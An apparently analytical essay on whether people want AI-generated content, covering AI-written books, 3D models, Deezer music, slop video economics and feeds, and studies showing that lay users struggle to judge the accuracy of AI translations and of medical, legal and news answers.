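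Some sales of AI books may have come at the expense of human authors. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, launch revenue per selling book fell in seven of the eight genres, even among books with no AI text. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre where AI arrived last and is least common. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales, but eight genres is a small sample and they differ in many other ways. Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who were active before language models have kept up their output of non-AI books, which is compatible with their earning less per book.

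### When another book costs nothing

Readers who subscribe to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook lending service, take less of a risk on an unfamiliar author. They pay a monthly fee to borrow from a large catalogue, so another book costs them nothing extra, and if it is bad, they lose only the time they spent reading it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres with many Kindle Unlimited titles to genres with fewer. Books with no AI text outsold books with substantial AI text in both groups, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with more Kindle Unlimited titles. The revenue gap was smaller by almost the same amount.

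Lower prices cannot explain why subscribers would choose AI books, because every book in the programme costs them the same. They may care less about quality because a bad book costs them nothing extra, or they may read so much that human authors cannot supply new books fast enough. The comparison is rough, though, because the sales data do not separate borrowing from buying and the researchers could only compare whole genres. Counts of pages read would be more informative, because they would show whether subscribers finish AI books or abandon them after a chapter.

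### Do the buyers have different tastes?

The bestsellers offer some evidence about taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each book was made up of phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five books indexed by Google and nowhere in a very large collection of web text. One such phrase, from an AI book, is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

The figure was 41.6% for the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 37.2% for the 200 top-earning books with none, and 19.1% for 200 books that had won or been finalists for major literary prizes or similar honours. On this measure, the AI bestsellers are much closer to the human bestsellers than either group is to the honoured books. People who buy self-published fiction seem to accept recycled phrasing whether or not AI wrote it. They may enjoy its familiarity, or they may buy the books for their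 plots and put up with the phrasing.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined whether buyers suspected that AI had produced a book they had read. It used 863 reviews of 78 non-fiction Amazon bestsellers, all giving three stars or fewer. A language model scored each review for this suspicion and found it in only 4.4% of them. The rate was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and no higher than 5.7% in any other category.

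Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others gave evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or passages that looked like pasted ChatGPT responses. For a few books, several reviewers independently reported such evidence. These readers discovered the fault only after paying, as buyers of experience goods often do.

The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Most people who rated it must have been fairly satisfied. They may have missed what the critical reviewers saw, or seen it and found the book useful anyway.

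The low overall rate does not show that readers tolerate AI, because a reader who never suspects AI has not decided to accept it. Dibia also did not establish which books AI had written, and some came out before ChatGPT existed.

### Buyers who can test the product

People who buy 3D models are often closer to being experts. CGTrader's customers include architects, game designers and video producers, who have to build on what they buy. Customers who print the models have even stricter requirements, because a print fails if the surface has gaps or the scale is wrong.

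These buyers are unimpressed with AI. In CGTrader's survey, 20% had tried it and found it not good enough, 7% used it only with heavy editing, and 5% thought it worked well. Among people who buy models for printing, 4% thought it worked well. Buyers ranked quality above price when choosing a marketplace. They can see many of the faults and have to deal with the consequences, so their behaviour matches the prediction in the earlier table for people who care about quality and can recognise it.

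A few buyers still find the cheaper AI-made models worth having. These models made up 2.6% of purchases but only 1.1% of revenue, so the average purchase of one brought in about 42% as much as the average purchase of a human-made model. AI's share of purchases rose from about 1% to 3.5% over the year, a shift CGTrader describes as "price-driven".

The ratio of 0.06 exaggerates how reluctant they are, because it compares new uploads with sales from the whole catalogue. According to Rogelberg, CGTrader began to accept AI-generated models only about a year before the report, and it has more than two million models in total. The company puts the growth in supply at 18.5%. If this means that the catalogue grew by 18.5% during the year, and 17.6% of the additions were AI, then AI models from that year made up

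0.176 × 0.185/1.185 = 2.7%

of the catalogue by the end of it. Their 2.6% of purchases would then be roughly what their number predicts. The buyers' doubts would show up mainly in the lower prices. If the 18.5% instead compares one year's uploads with the previous year's, this calculation does not work, but AI's share of the catalogue would still be well below its share of uploads.

Sales on the site may also understate demand for AI-made work. Someone who wants a simple AI-generated object can make one with a generator instead of buying it from a designer who used the same tool. The site would then record no AI sale, even though the person chose AI.

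CGTrader has an interest in how people read these numbers. When it announced the report, it told the designers who supply its models that "human-made work won". But it has also invested in AI. 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market, But Almost No One Is Buying Them* describes CGTrader's partnership with the Chinese technology company Tencent on AI tools for designers. CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lašaitė, told 404 Media that the site's rankings favour models that sell well and get good ratings. This helps buyers avoid bad models but also makes any newly uploaded model harder to find.

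Buyers have been more receptive to AI-made images than to AI-made 3D models. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace after it gained AI-generated work, and found that AI images crowded out the production of other images but raised the quality and variety of what people bought. This may be because buyers can mostly judge an illustration before paying for it, while a 3D model that looks fine in a preview may have a structure that is useless for animation or printing. Image generators may also have been better at their task than 3D generators.

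### What people hear on Deezer

Deezer's figures are the most lopsided and the hardest to interpret. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* reports that AI tracks passed half of uploads in June 2026, up from 44% in April. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of uploads on peak days. These tracks drew 1% to 3% of streams, and most of those streams did not come from people enjoying the music.

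Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, someone typically uploads music and has automated accounts play it to collect royalties. If 85% is also right for 2026, and AI tracks get 1% to 3% of all streams, then genuine listening to them makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The true share could be higher, since 85% is the upper limit. If 70% of the AI streams were fraudulent, it would be 0.3% to 0.9%.

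Fraudsters who plan to have bots play their tracks can upload thousands without needing any of them to appeal to people. Much of the supply was therefore never a serious attempt to find listeners, so its failure to find them is weak evidence of what listeners like.

As with 3D models, comparing AI music's share of listening with its share of uploads is unfair to AI, because people also listen to decades of older music. Paste reports that Deezer identified about 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, in a catalogue of 120 million, which is about 11%, not the 1% that the article gives. AI tracks' share of genuine listening is still only a small fraction of that. But the catalogue includes the most popular songs ever recorded. A fairer comparison would be with new tracks by unknown human musicians, many of which probably get very few plays too.

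Deezer itself limits how often AI tracks are played. It excludes those it detects from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so people who let the service choose their music should rarely hear one. Paste reports that the company also planned to delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. Playing another track on a subscription costs the listener nothing, as with another video on an advertising-funded feed, so what people hear depends heavily on what the service promotes.

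Evidence from other streaming services suggests that many people have AI music without knowing it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of 6,672 streaming users surveyed in eight countries think their playlists contain no fully AI-generated music. Wendel also reports that, in a different group of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% had some in their music libraries.

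If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of people would have an AI track while believing they had none, since 74% and 57% add up to 131%. But the groups may differ, because people who switch services may be unusually keen listeners with large libraries. A single AI track among thousands is enough to put someone in the 57%. The finding shows that many people have AI tracks in their libraries, but not that they listen to them much.

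Listeners would have trouble recognising AI tracks by ear. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, 12.5% of people would have passed by guessing at random, so a 3% pass rate would mean that people made systematic mistakes, perhaps by assuming that most songs were human.

Many listeners nevertheless say they care whether music is AI-generated. In the 2026 survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service was recommending fully AI-generated music, and 41% wanted to filter it out. But 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

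Deezer plans to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes AI music from search results, which will allow a better test of these preferences. If many people turn it on and leave it on, they care where music comes from even when they cannot hear the difference. Low use will be harder to interpret, because people often leave settings alone and those who rarely come across AI music have little reason to change this one.

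## Why does low-effort AI content hold an audience on free feeds?

Unlike Deezer, social media companies include many AI videos in their automatic recommendations. Li and Banks cite an interview in which Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, said Facebook treats AI-generated content the same as human-made content. AI videos can therefore reach people who never searched for them and pay nothing to watch.

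### How cheap videos make money

A producer generates a video with AI and uploads it to a platform. The platform's ranking system uses signals such as likes, follows and past scrolling to predict which videos will hold people's attention, and recommends those more widely. The platform sells advertising and pays some uploaders according to their views. As of August 2026, for example, TikTok's reward programme required at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days.

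A producer doesn't have to know in advance what people will watch. Suppose each video costs *c* to make, a share *h* of the videos become hits, each hit gets *V* views, and the platform pays *r* per thousand views. Ignoring the few views that the failures get, the producer breaks even when

*h* × *V* × *r*/1000 = *c*, and therefore *h* = 1000*c*/(*r* × *V*).

*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription let people make clips of up to 25 seconds with the advanced version of Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since discontinued. If a producer paid for that subscription, put in $300 worth of work a month and made 100 videos a month, each video would cost $5.

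The table's higher payment rate is based on Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which estimates that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, could earn $4.25 million a year. The channel has 2.07 billion views, so this is about $2 per thousand. The estimate comes from the website Social Blade, which multiplies views by an average rate, so the $2 is an assumption and not a record of what YouTube paid. Short videos may earn far less, so the table also includes a rate of 4 cents per thousand. It applies these rates to hits of one million and four million views. Four million is about the average for the channel's roughly 500 videos.

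| Payment per 1,000 views | Views per hit | Earnings per hit | Hits needed at $5 a video | Hits needed at $500 a video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 1 million | $2,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4 |
| $2.00 | 4 million | $8,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 16 |
| $0.04 | 1 million | $40 | 1 in 8 | cannot break even |
| $0.04 | 4 million | $160 | 1 in 32 | cannot break even |

At the higher rate, 399 of 400 cheap videos can fail without the producer losing money. At the lower rate, the producer needs more hits, but someone who spends $500 per video loses money even if every one is a hit. Producers can also improve their odds by copying what worked. Many of Bandar Apna Dost's videos are variations on the same set-ups.

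The same payment is worth more to people with low wages. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who found that most slop producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Brazil, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage. *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users* reports that Kapwing looked at the top 100 channels in every country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that contained only AI slop. Together, those 278 had 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year. The ten highest earners made about $34 million of that. Kapwing looked only at successful channels, so the figures don't measure how many producers earned little or nothing.

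A platform can make low-effort AI content less attractive to produce by refusing to pay for it. YouTube has moved to stop payments for mass-produced and repetitive videos, and *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the platform now excludes fully AI-generated tracks from its subscription payouts. YouTube has also removed some channels. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) counts 16, with 4.7 billion views between them, and describes complaints from people who make their own videos but never show their faces. Producers with another source of income may carry on without YouTube's money. The South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom, for example, which shows cute pets defeating wild animals, has 2.02 billion views and a profile link that appears to earn commission from an online shop.

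### How much AI video people see

Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, has also tested what YouTube and TikTok show new users. In October 2025, its researchers opened a YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos, were AI-generated (21%). When they repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026, 294 of the first 500 videos were AI slop (59%), according to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*.

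Each figure comes from a single account, and another account might have produced a very different one. Kapwing concludes that TikTok shows new users about three times as much slop as YouTube, but the tests were seven months apart, and AI video may have become more common on both platforms in that time. The researchers also counted any TikTok video with obviously AI-generated visuals as slop, so their total includes AI videos that viewers may have thought were good and leaves out any that looked real enough to fool the researchers.

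A new account shows what a platform recommends before it has data on the user's tastes. Futurism reports that TikTok serves even more slop once an account shows an interest in AI, so people who like slop probably see more than 59%, and people who skip it may see less. Neither test measured how long anyone watched. View counts are the main evidence of viewing time, but they are weak because some views last only a moment and some come from bots.

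Kapwing's researchers also checked 10,742 TikTok videos under popular hashtags. AI slop made up 57% of the videos for children and about a third of those on science and education, health and history, but less than 2% of those on fitness, music and fashion. Fitness viewers may want to see a real person do the exercise, while many people watching a video about what lemons do to the body have no way to check its claims. Animation also suits scientific subjects, which could explain some of the difference.

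Children are the clearest example of viewers who cannot judge what they watch. In one TikTok video for preschoolers, Sesame Street characters count cookies, and the numbers don't match the cookies. A child still learning to count is unlikely to notice, and a parent who has handed over the phone may not be watching.

### Feeds with nothing but AI

In late September 2025 Meta added Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, to its Meta AI app. Days later OpenAI launched the Sora app, where people could generate short videos and scroll through other people's. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora topped Apple's App Store charts and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

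Interest in the Sora app soon fell. ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* reports that downloads fell from 3.33 million in November to 1.13 million in February. Daily users peaked at around a million, then dropped by more than half. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the app. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but that deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

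OpenAI was losing roughly $1 million a day on Sora, or more than $2 for each of its fewer than 500,000 daily users. In-app purchases had brought in only about $2.1 million. A bulk producer on TikTok pays once to make a video, and TikTok pays to show it. OpenAI had to run both the video model and the feed, and it wanted the computing power for other products. Sora's closure is therefore weaker evidence about what viewers like than the earlier fall in users.

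Vibes has survived longer, but it started small. Briefly's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed*, a summary of a press report, puts it at about 2 million daily users in November 2025, when Threads, Meta's text-based social network, had 150 million. Vibes was growing by about 1% a week, which would double its audience in about 70 weeks. Early in 2026, Meta began testing a separate Vibes app and announced that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. As Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* (2026) points out, Vibes had not existed a year earlier, so a jump like this was almost inevitable.

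Many people watched AI videos on other apps. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* argues that the audience was on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of monthly users, while the Sora app had about 5 million. People whose feeds already mixed friends, favourite creators and some AI videos had little reason to open another app that showed only AI videos. Any new social app faces this problem, so Sora's decline does not prove that people dislike AI video, though it suggests that few like it enough to look for it.

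Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* reports that some people who loved the Sora app browsed its feed but spent much more time making their own videos.

### When viewing time misstates what people want

Ranking systems treat viewing as a sign that people want more of the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

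Kleinberg and colleagues model online platforms in general, not AI. They divide each user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time the user will waste there. The researchers treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones.

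The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side, while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that an item makes the impulsive side want another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive side keeps the user watching for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, each of which wastes *W*. The expected length of a visit is therefore

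*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and its expected benefit to the user is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Suppose that *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9. The table shows the effect of a more moreish feed, and then the effect if the platform instead makes the items interesting for longer.

| Feed | Items watched (*T*) | Benefit to the user (*S*) |
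|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| *p* = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| *p* = 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| *p* above 0.833 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |
| *p* = 0, with *q* raised to 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

A visit of 15 items can be worth 7.5 to the user or nothing, and the platform cannot tell which from the length of the visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how strongly its feed tempts people to keep watching, and it picks the setting that keeps them watching longest, users get no benefit, whatever the values of the other parameters. This happens even if the company wants to make its users happy and has mistaken viewing for enjoyment.

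Moreish content is not always bad for people. In another of the paper's examples, making items more moreish also makes them more valuable, as when a funnier video is both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. In such cases, viewing time and benefit rise together at first, then diverge.

The model shows that people could watch heavily and still regret it, but not how often this happens. In the experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, people who gave up social media seemed no less happy and sometimes happier, but they gave up social media as a whole, not just AI videos. Cheap generation could plausibly make the problem worse, because producers can try hundreds of variations on a video and the ranking system will pick out those that are hardest to stop watching. It could equally turn up videos that people are glad to have seen.

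Platforms can get better information by asking users directly. YouTube has tested surveys in which viewers flag slop, and in October 2026 Meta began asking Facebook users what they would like to see in their feeds (Bell, 2026, *Don't like your Facebook feed?*). People stop to think before they answer, so their answers are closer to the model's reflective side. The answers will help only if the companies act on them even when that reduces viewing.

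### What viewers get out of it

Kommers and colleagues argue that slop meets a real demand. Many things that a few people would like to watch or read never get made because the audience is too small to cover the cost. AI lowers the cost so far that the audience can be a single person. Someone might want advice from a simulated Power Ranger, or a realistic picture of themselves walking on the moon because it captures how they feel. A video of someone dancing may interest only the dancer's family, who find it hilarious.

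Their essay offers examples rather than measurements, but it fits what people did on Sora and the results of a study that YouTube commissioned. Hutchinson's *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of people who post videos wanted to use AI to put themselves in their videos. YouTube offers AI tools to these people, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is plausible that they want this.

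The argument is weaker for the videos with the largest audiences. A monkey channel with two billion views is not serving a niche that human producers had neglected, and its near-identical episodes are impersonal. If viewers get something from the channel, it is probably ordinary entertainment.

Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase "AI slop" between January 2023 and October 2025. They coded 68 as expressing enjoyment and 103 as resisting slop, for example by blaming those responsible or trying to avoid it. The largest group, 305, described faults such as merged bodies, cruelty to animals and plots that made no sense.

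Many who enjoyed slop could see these faults. One person's favourite kind was an "insane disaster", such as a video of people falling from a thrill ride on a cliff. Others called slop a guilty pleasure or said they never skipped it. Pointing out that the plot makes no sense would not put such viewers off, because the absurdity is part of the joke. Their tastes differ from the critics', at least while they are watching.

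Others reported clicking "not interested" hundreds of times, or deleting a decade of viewing history, only for slop to return. If their accounts are accurate, some views on these videos come from people who had already told the platform they did not want them. An angry comment can make things worse, because it may count as engagement just as an admiring one does.

The sample probably makes slop look less popular than it is. Li and Banks searched for a pejorative phrase, partly in forums for discussing AI's failures. Someone who likes a video of a cat buying an engagement ring is more likely to call it a cat video than to use that phrase. The 68 are therefore good evidence that some people knowingly enjoy slop, but they don't show how many do.

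### Convenience, impulse and taste

In general surveys, many people say they dislike AI content. Gartner, a research firm, published a survey of 307 US consumers in March 2026 in which 49% said that generative AI had made content worse. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be nearly six percentage points either way. Respondents were also judging content in general, including whatever they had read about AI, and could only count the AI content they had recognised. Someone can sincerely say that AI has made the internet worse and still watch low-effort AI videos.

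That combination is hard to explain if viewers do not care about quality at all. Inability to tell is a good explanation for small children and for some health and history videos, but not for videos of a ginger cat with human fingers. Taste explains why some people laugh at the cat, and perhaps why some make videos of themselves, but Sora and Vibes should have done better if taste were the main reason for slop's audience.

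Convenience explains more of the evidence. The AI video is already playing, and swiping or searching for a better one may not work. In the earlier inequality, the saving *s* is only a little effort, but the weight on quality *w* is also low because a bad video wastes only a few seconds. People can therefore see that a video is poor, prefer something better and still let it run. When watching AI video required opening a separate app, the saving disappeared and most people didn't switch.

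Kleinberg and colleagues' model complicates this explanation, because the viewer may never have weighed the saving against the loss. A platform could test this by replacing the AI videos in some users' feeds with human-made ones on similar subjects, without telling them, and later asking all users whether their time had been well spent. If users with the replacements watched less but were more satisfied than the others, impulse would be a large part of slop's appeal. If they watched less and were less satisfied, they had probably liked the AI videos. If the two groups did not differ, the AI videos had been interchangeable with the human-made ones.

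A viewer can reasonably let one poor 15-second video run to avoid the effort of looking for another. After doing so 80 times, the viewer has spent 20 minutes on videos they may not have wanted to see.

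## What happens when users cannot tell whether an answer is right?

A bad 15-second video wastes 15 seconds of its viewer's time. Someone who asks a chatbot about a baby's cough, an eviction threat or the last day to register to vote can lose much more, so they presumably care whether the answer is right (their *w* in the earlier inequality is high). If they still accept answers that a specialist would reject, they probably cannot see what is wrong, or lack the time or money to find out.

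### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

Machine translation is an older and clearer case than medicine or law. The people who need a translation usually can't compare it with the original, but anyone who knows both languages can.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 2020 results of WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. They collected English-to-German and Chinese-to-English news translations by leading systems and by people. Professional translators and crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) scored the same translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with the original text alongside.

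A separate group of professionals marked individual errors. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. The table shows some of the results for English to German.

| Translation | Crowd workers' score | Professionals' score | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Second human translation | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
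| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Crowd workers scored the second human translation only 0.09 points above the best machine system, while professionals scored it 0.95 points above. The crowd workers' *d*, how much better the better version seemed to them, was close to zero. For Chinese to English, crowd workers ranked a machine system first, while professionals ranked both human translations above every machine system.

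The crowd workers may have judged translations partly by how literal they were. Linguists had reworded a standard translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. Crowd workers scored this paraphrase below the best machine system, while professionals scored it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easy to rate.

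Fluency is another misleading cue. In Chinese-to-English translation, the machine systems averaged 5.33 error points per segment and the human translators 3.53. Accuracy errors, mostly mistranslations, accounted for 72% of that 1.80-point gap (1.30 points), and fluency errors for about 3% (0.06 points). Someone who reads only English can notice clumsy grammar but will miss many mistranslations if the sentence makes sense, so the machine's text would have looked almost as good to them as a person's.

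Even a bilingual rater can miss translation errors when judging single sentences. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that some errors can be seen only with the surrounding text, and questions an earlier claim of human-machine parity partly for this reason.

Since 2024, WMT has asked annotators in its main translation evaluation to highlight errors before giving a score. General-purpose language models have also replaced the specialised systems of 2020 at the top of its rankings. The 2021 figures are therefore better evidence about raters than about how well machines translate now.

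### Medical answers that seem valid

A patient has no original text to compare with a chatbot's answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well lay people could judge such answers. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online healthcare platform, and generated a second answer to each with GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

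Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed an answer as low-accuracy if most of the physicians chose "maybe" or "no", and 44% of the AI answers fell into this group. In the main experiment, 96 lay people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
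|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who thought the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Ease of understanding (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers slightly below the high-accuracy ones, but this would give a patient very little protection. Suppose someone receives GPT-3's answers in the proportions that the physicians found, and accepts valid-looking ones at the rates in the table. The low-accuracy share of the answers they accept is

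(0.44 × 0.87)/(0.44 × 0.87 + 0.56 × 0.95) = 42%.

This user's judgement has lowered the share of inaccurate answers from 44% to 42%. If 5% of a newer model's answers were inaccurate, the same judgement would lower that share to 4.6%. A user like this gains far more from a more accurate model than from reading answers carefully.

Ease of understanding was probably one of the cues. Participants found both kinds of AI answer significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers, although the three sets of answers did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula. Some doctors had typed in a hurry, and the formula would not measure the effects of that. One doctor's answer about taping an athlete's fingers includes the words "iif" and "circulaiton", while GPT-3's answer to the same question is tidy.

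A tidy answer can miss the point of the question. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed", which sounds sensibly cautious to anyone who doesn't know the cause.

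The physicians' accuracy ratings are also open to question, because the physicians knew they were judging AI. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which were which, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four rated both sets knowing the source, and they rated the AI's answers lower. Some answers may therefore have been placed in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians knew an AI wrote them. The researchers also did not sort the doctors' answers by accuracy, so some of those may have been wrong too. The study clearly shows that lay readers did not draw the distinctions the physicians drew, but it is weaker evidence that they trusted bad advice as much as good.

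Experts sometimes prefer the AI's answers. In an earlier study by John Ayers and colleagues, expert evaluators compared replies to patients' questions on a public forum and judged ChatGPT's better and more empathetic than physicians'. Lay approval of an AI answer is therefore not a sign that the answer is wrong. In Shekar and colleagues' data, the answers lay people rated highest were the ones the physicians considered accurate. A kind tone may be part of a good medical answer, since a frightened patient may need reassurance as well as facts, but it does not show whether the facts are right.

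Shekar and colleagues asked the raters to imagine being the patient. A real patient might read more carefully or know more about the condition, but higher stakes would not give people medical knowledge they lack. Participants said they would be fairly likely to look for more information, and this likelihood did not differ significantly between accurate and inaccurate advice. This fits the earlier prediction that people who cannot tell whether an answer is right will seek second opinions without knowing when they most need one.

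### Legal advice from a lawyer or a model

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on legal advice with 288 people living in Britain. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by Reddit posts. GPT-4o answered them all, and three specialist lawyers each answered those in their own field. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

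| | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source disclosed, first experiment | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Participants who did not know the source of the advice were more confident in GPT-4o's advice than in the lawyers'. The gap was small but appeared in both experiments. There was no significant difference among participants who knew the source, because they rated the lawyers' advice higher than the other group did. They rated GPT-4o's advice no lower, although an AI label lowers ratings of fiction.

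In the third experiment, participants guessed whether a lawyer or an AI had written each text, and did only slightly better than chance. Given one text by each, they would rate the lawyer's text as more likely to be written by a lawyer about 59% of the time.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so the preference for GPT-4o does not prove that anyone preferred bad advice. But on some questions, GPT-4o's answer conflicts with the lawyer's. One person was building a metal fence when the council refused permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o's answer cited two planning laws and advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that those limits do not restrict its material or colour unless the property is a listed building or in a protected area.

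If the lawyer is right and the house is ordinary, someone who follows GPT-4o's advice gives up a fence they were entitled to build. Like many buyers of credence goods, they may never learn that the advice was wrong, because nothing goes wrong when they follow it.

Another user asked about a driver's ticket under what they called the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and described what the law prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the user probably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained a different offence. Both answers refer confidently to a statute, so a lay reader has no reason to doubt either.

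Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read. They scored 72 on an index where 60 counts as "very difficult", while the lawyers' answers scored 57. The researchers also note that lawyers tend to hedge, while language models often sound overconfident.

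Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since the medical participants trusted answers they found easier. People may expect a doctor to be clear and a lawyer to be technical, and trust text that matches their expectations. Neither experiment varied the style while keeping the advice the same. Rewriting the lawyers' advice in GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o's advice in the lawyers' style, would show whether participants were responding to the wording or the content.

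The lawyers were also unpaid, and lawyers rarely advise clients in a single paragraph. A real client could ask questions, and the lawyer could ask whether the house was in a conservation area. That exchange may be more useful than the paragraph, and the experiment left it out for both sides.

### News answers and the sources they cite

A chatbot's answer about the news often comes with links that let the user check it, unlike most medical and legal advice. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest studies of such answers. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists assessed 2,709 answers.

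They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common fault was sourcing (31%), which included claims that the cited source did not support and answers with no source. 20% of the answers had significant accuracy problems. Gemini had problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

In one example, a French journalist asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini based its answer on a Radio France comedy segment and presented the joke as reporting. The link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the quoted material. A listener who knew the programme would have spotted the mistake, but the name of a national broadcaster would have made the answer look more reliable to other readers.

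*AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which people's trust in an AI answer depended on the news organisations it named. But only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Most users therefore see that an answer has sources but don't check whether those sources support it, which is where the journalists found the most faults.

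An assistant's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A companion toolkit by the EBU and BBC lists an "over-confident tone" among assistants' faults. The assistants in the study refused only 0.5% of the questions, down from 3% in an earlier BBC test. When an assistant almost never declines to answer, users can't take an answer as a sign that the assistant has good information.

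The figures may exaggerate the problem. The journalists knew they were judging AI, and their organisations compete with it for readers and want more control over how it uses their work. The journalists also told each assistant to use their own organisation's material where possible. Ordinary users seldom do this, and it gave the assistants more chances to cite the wrong thing. The journalists did not assess any human-written answers, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 45%.

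The assistants had improved, though. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Some newer evidence on sourcing comes from an early 2026 study commissioned by *The New York Times* and cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). In that study, Google's AI summaries often referred to sources that did not support them, with an error rate between 37% and 56%, depending on the model.

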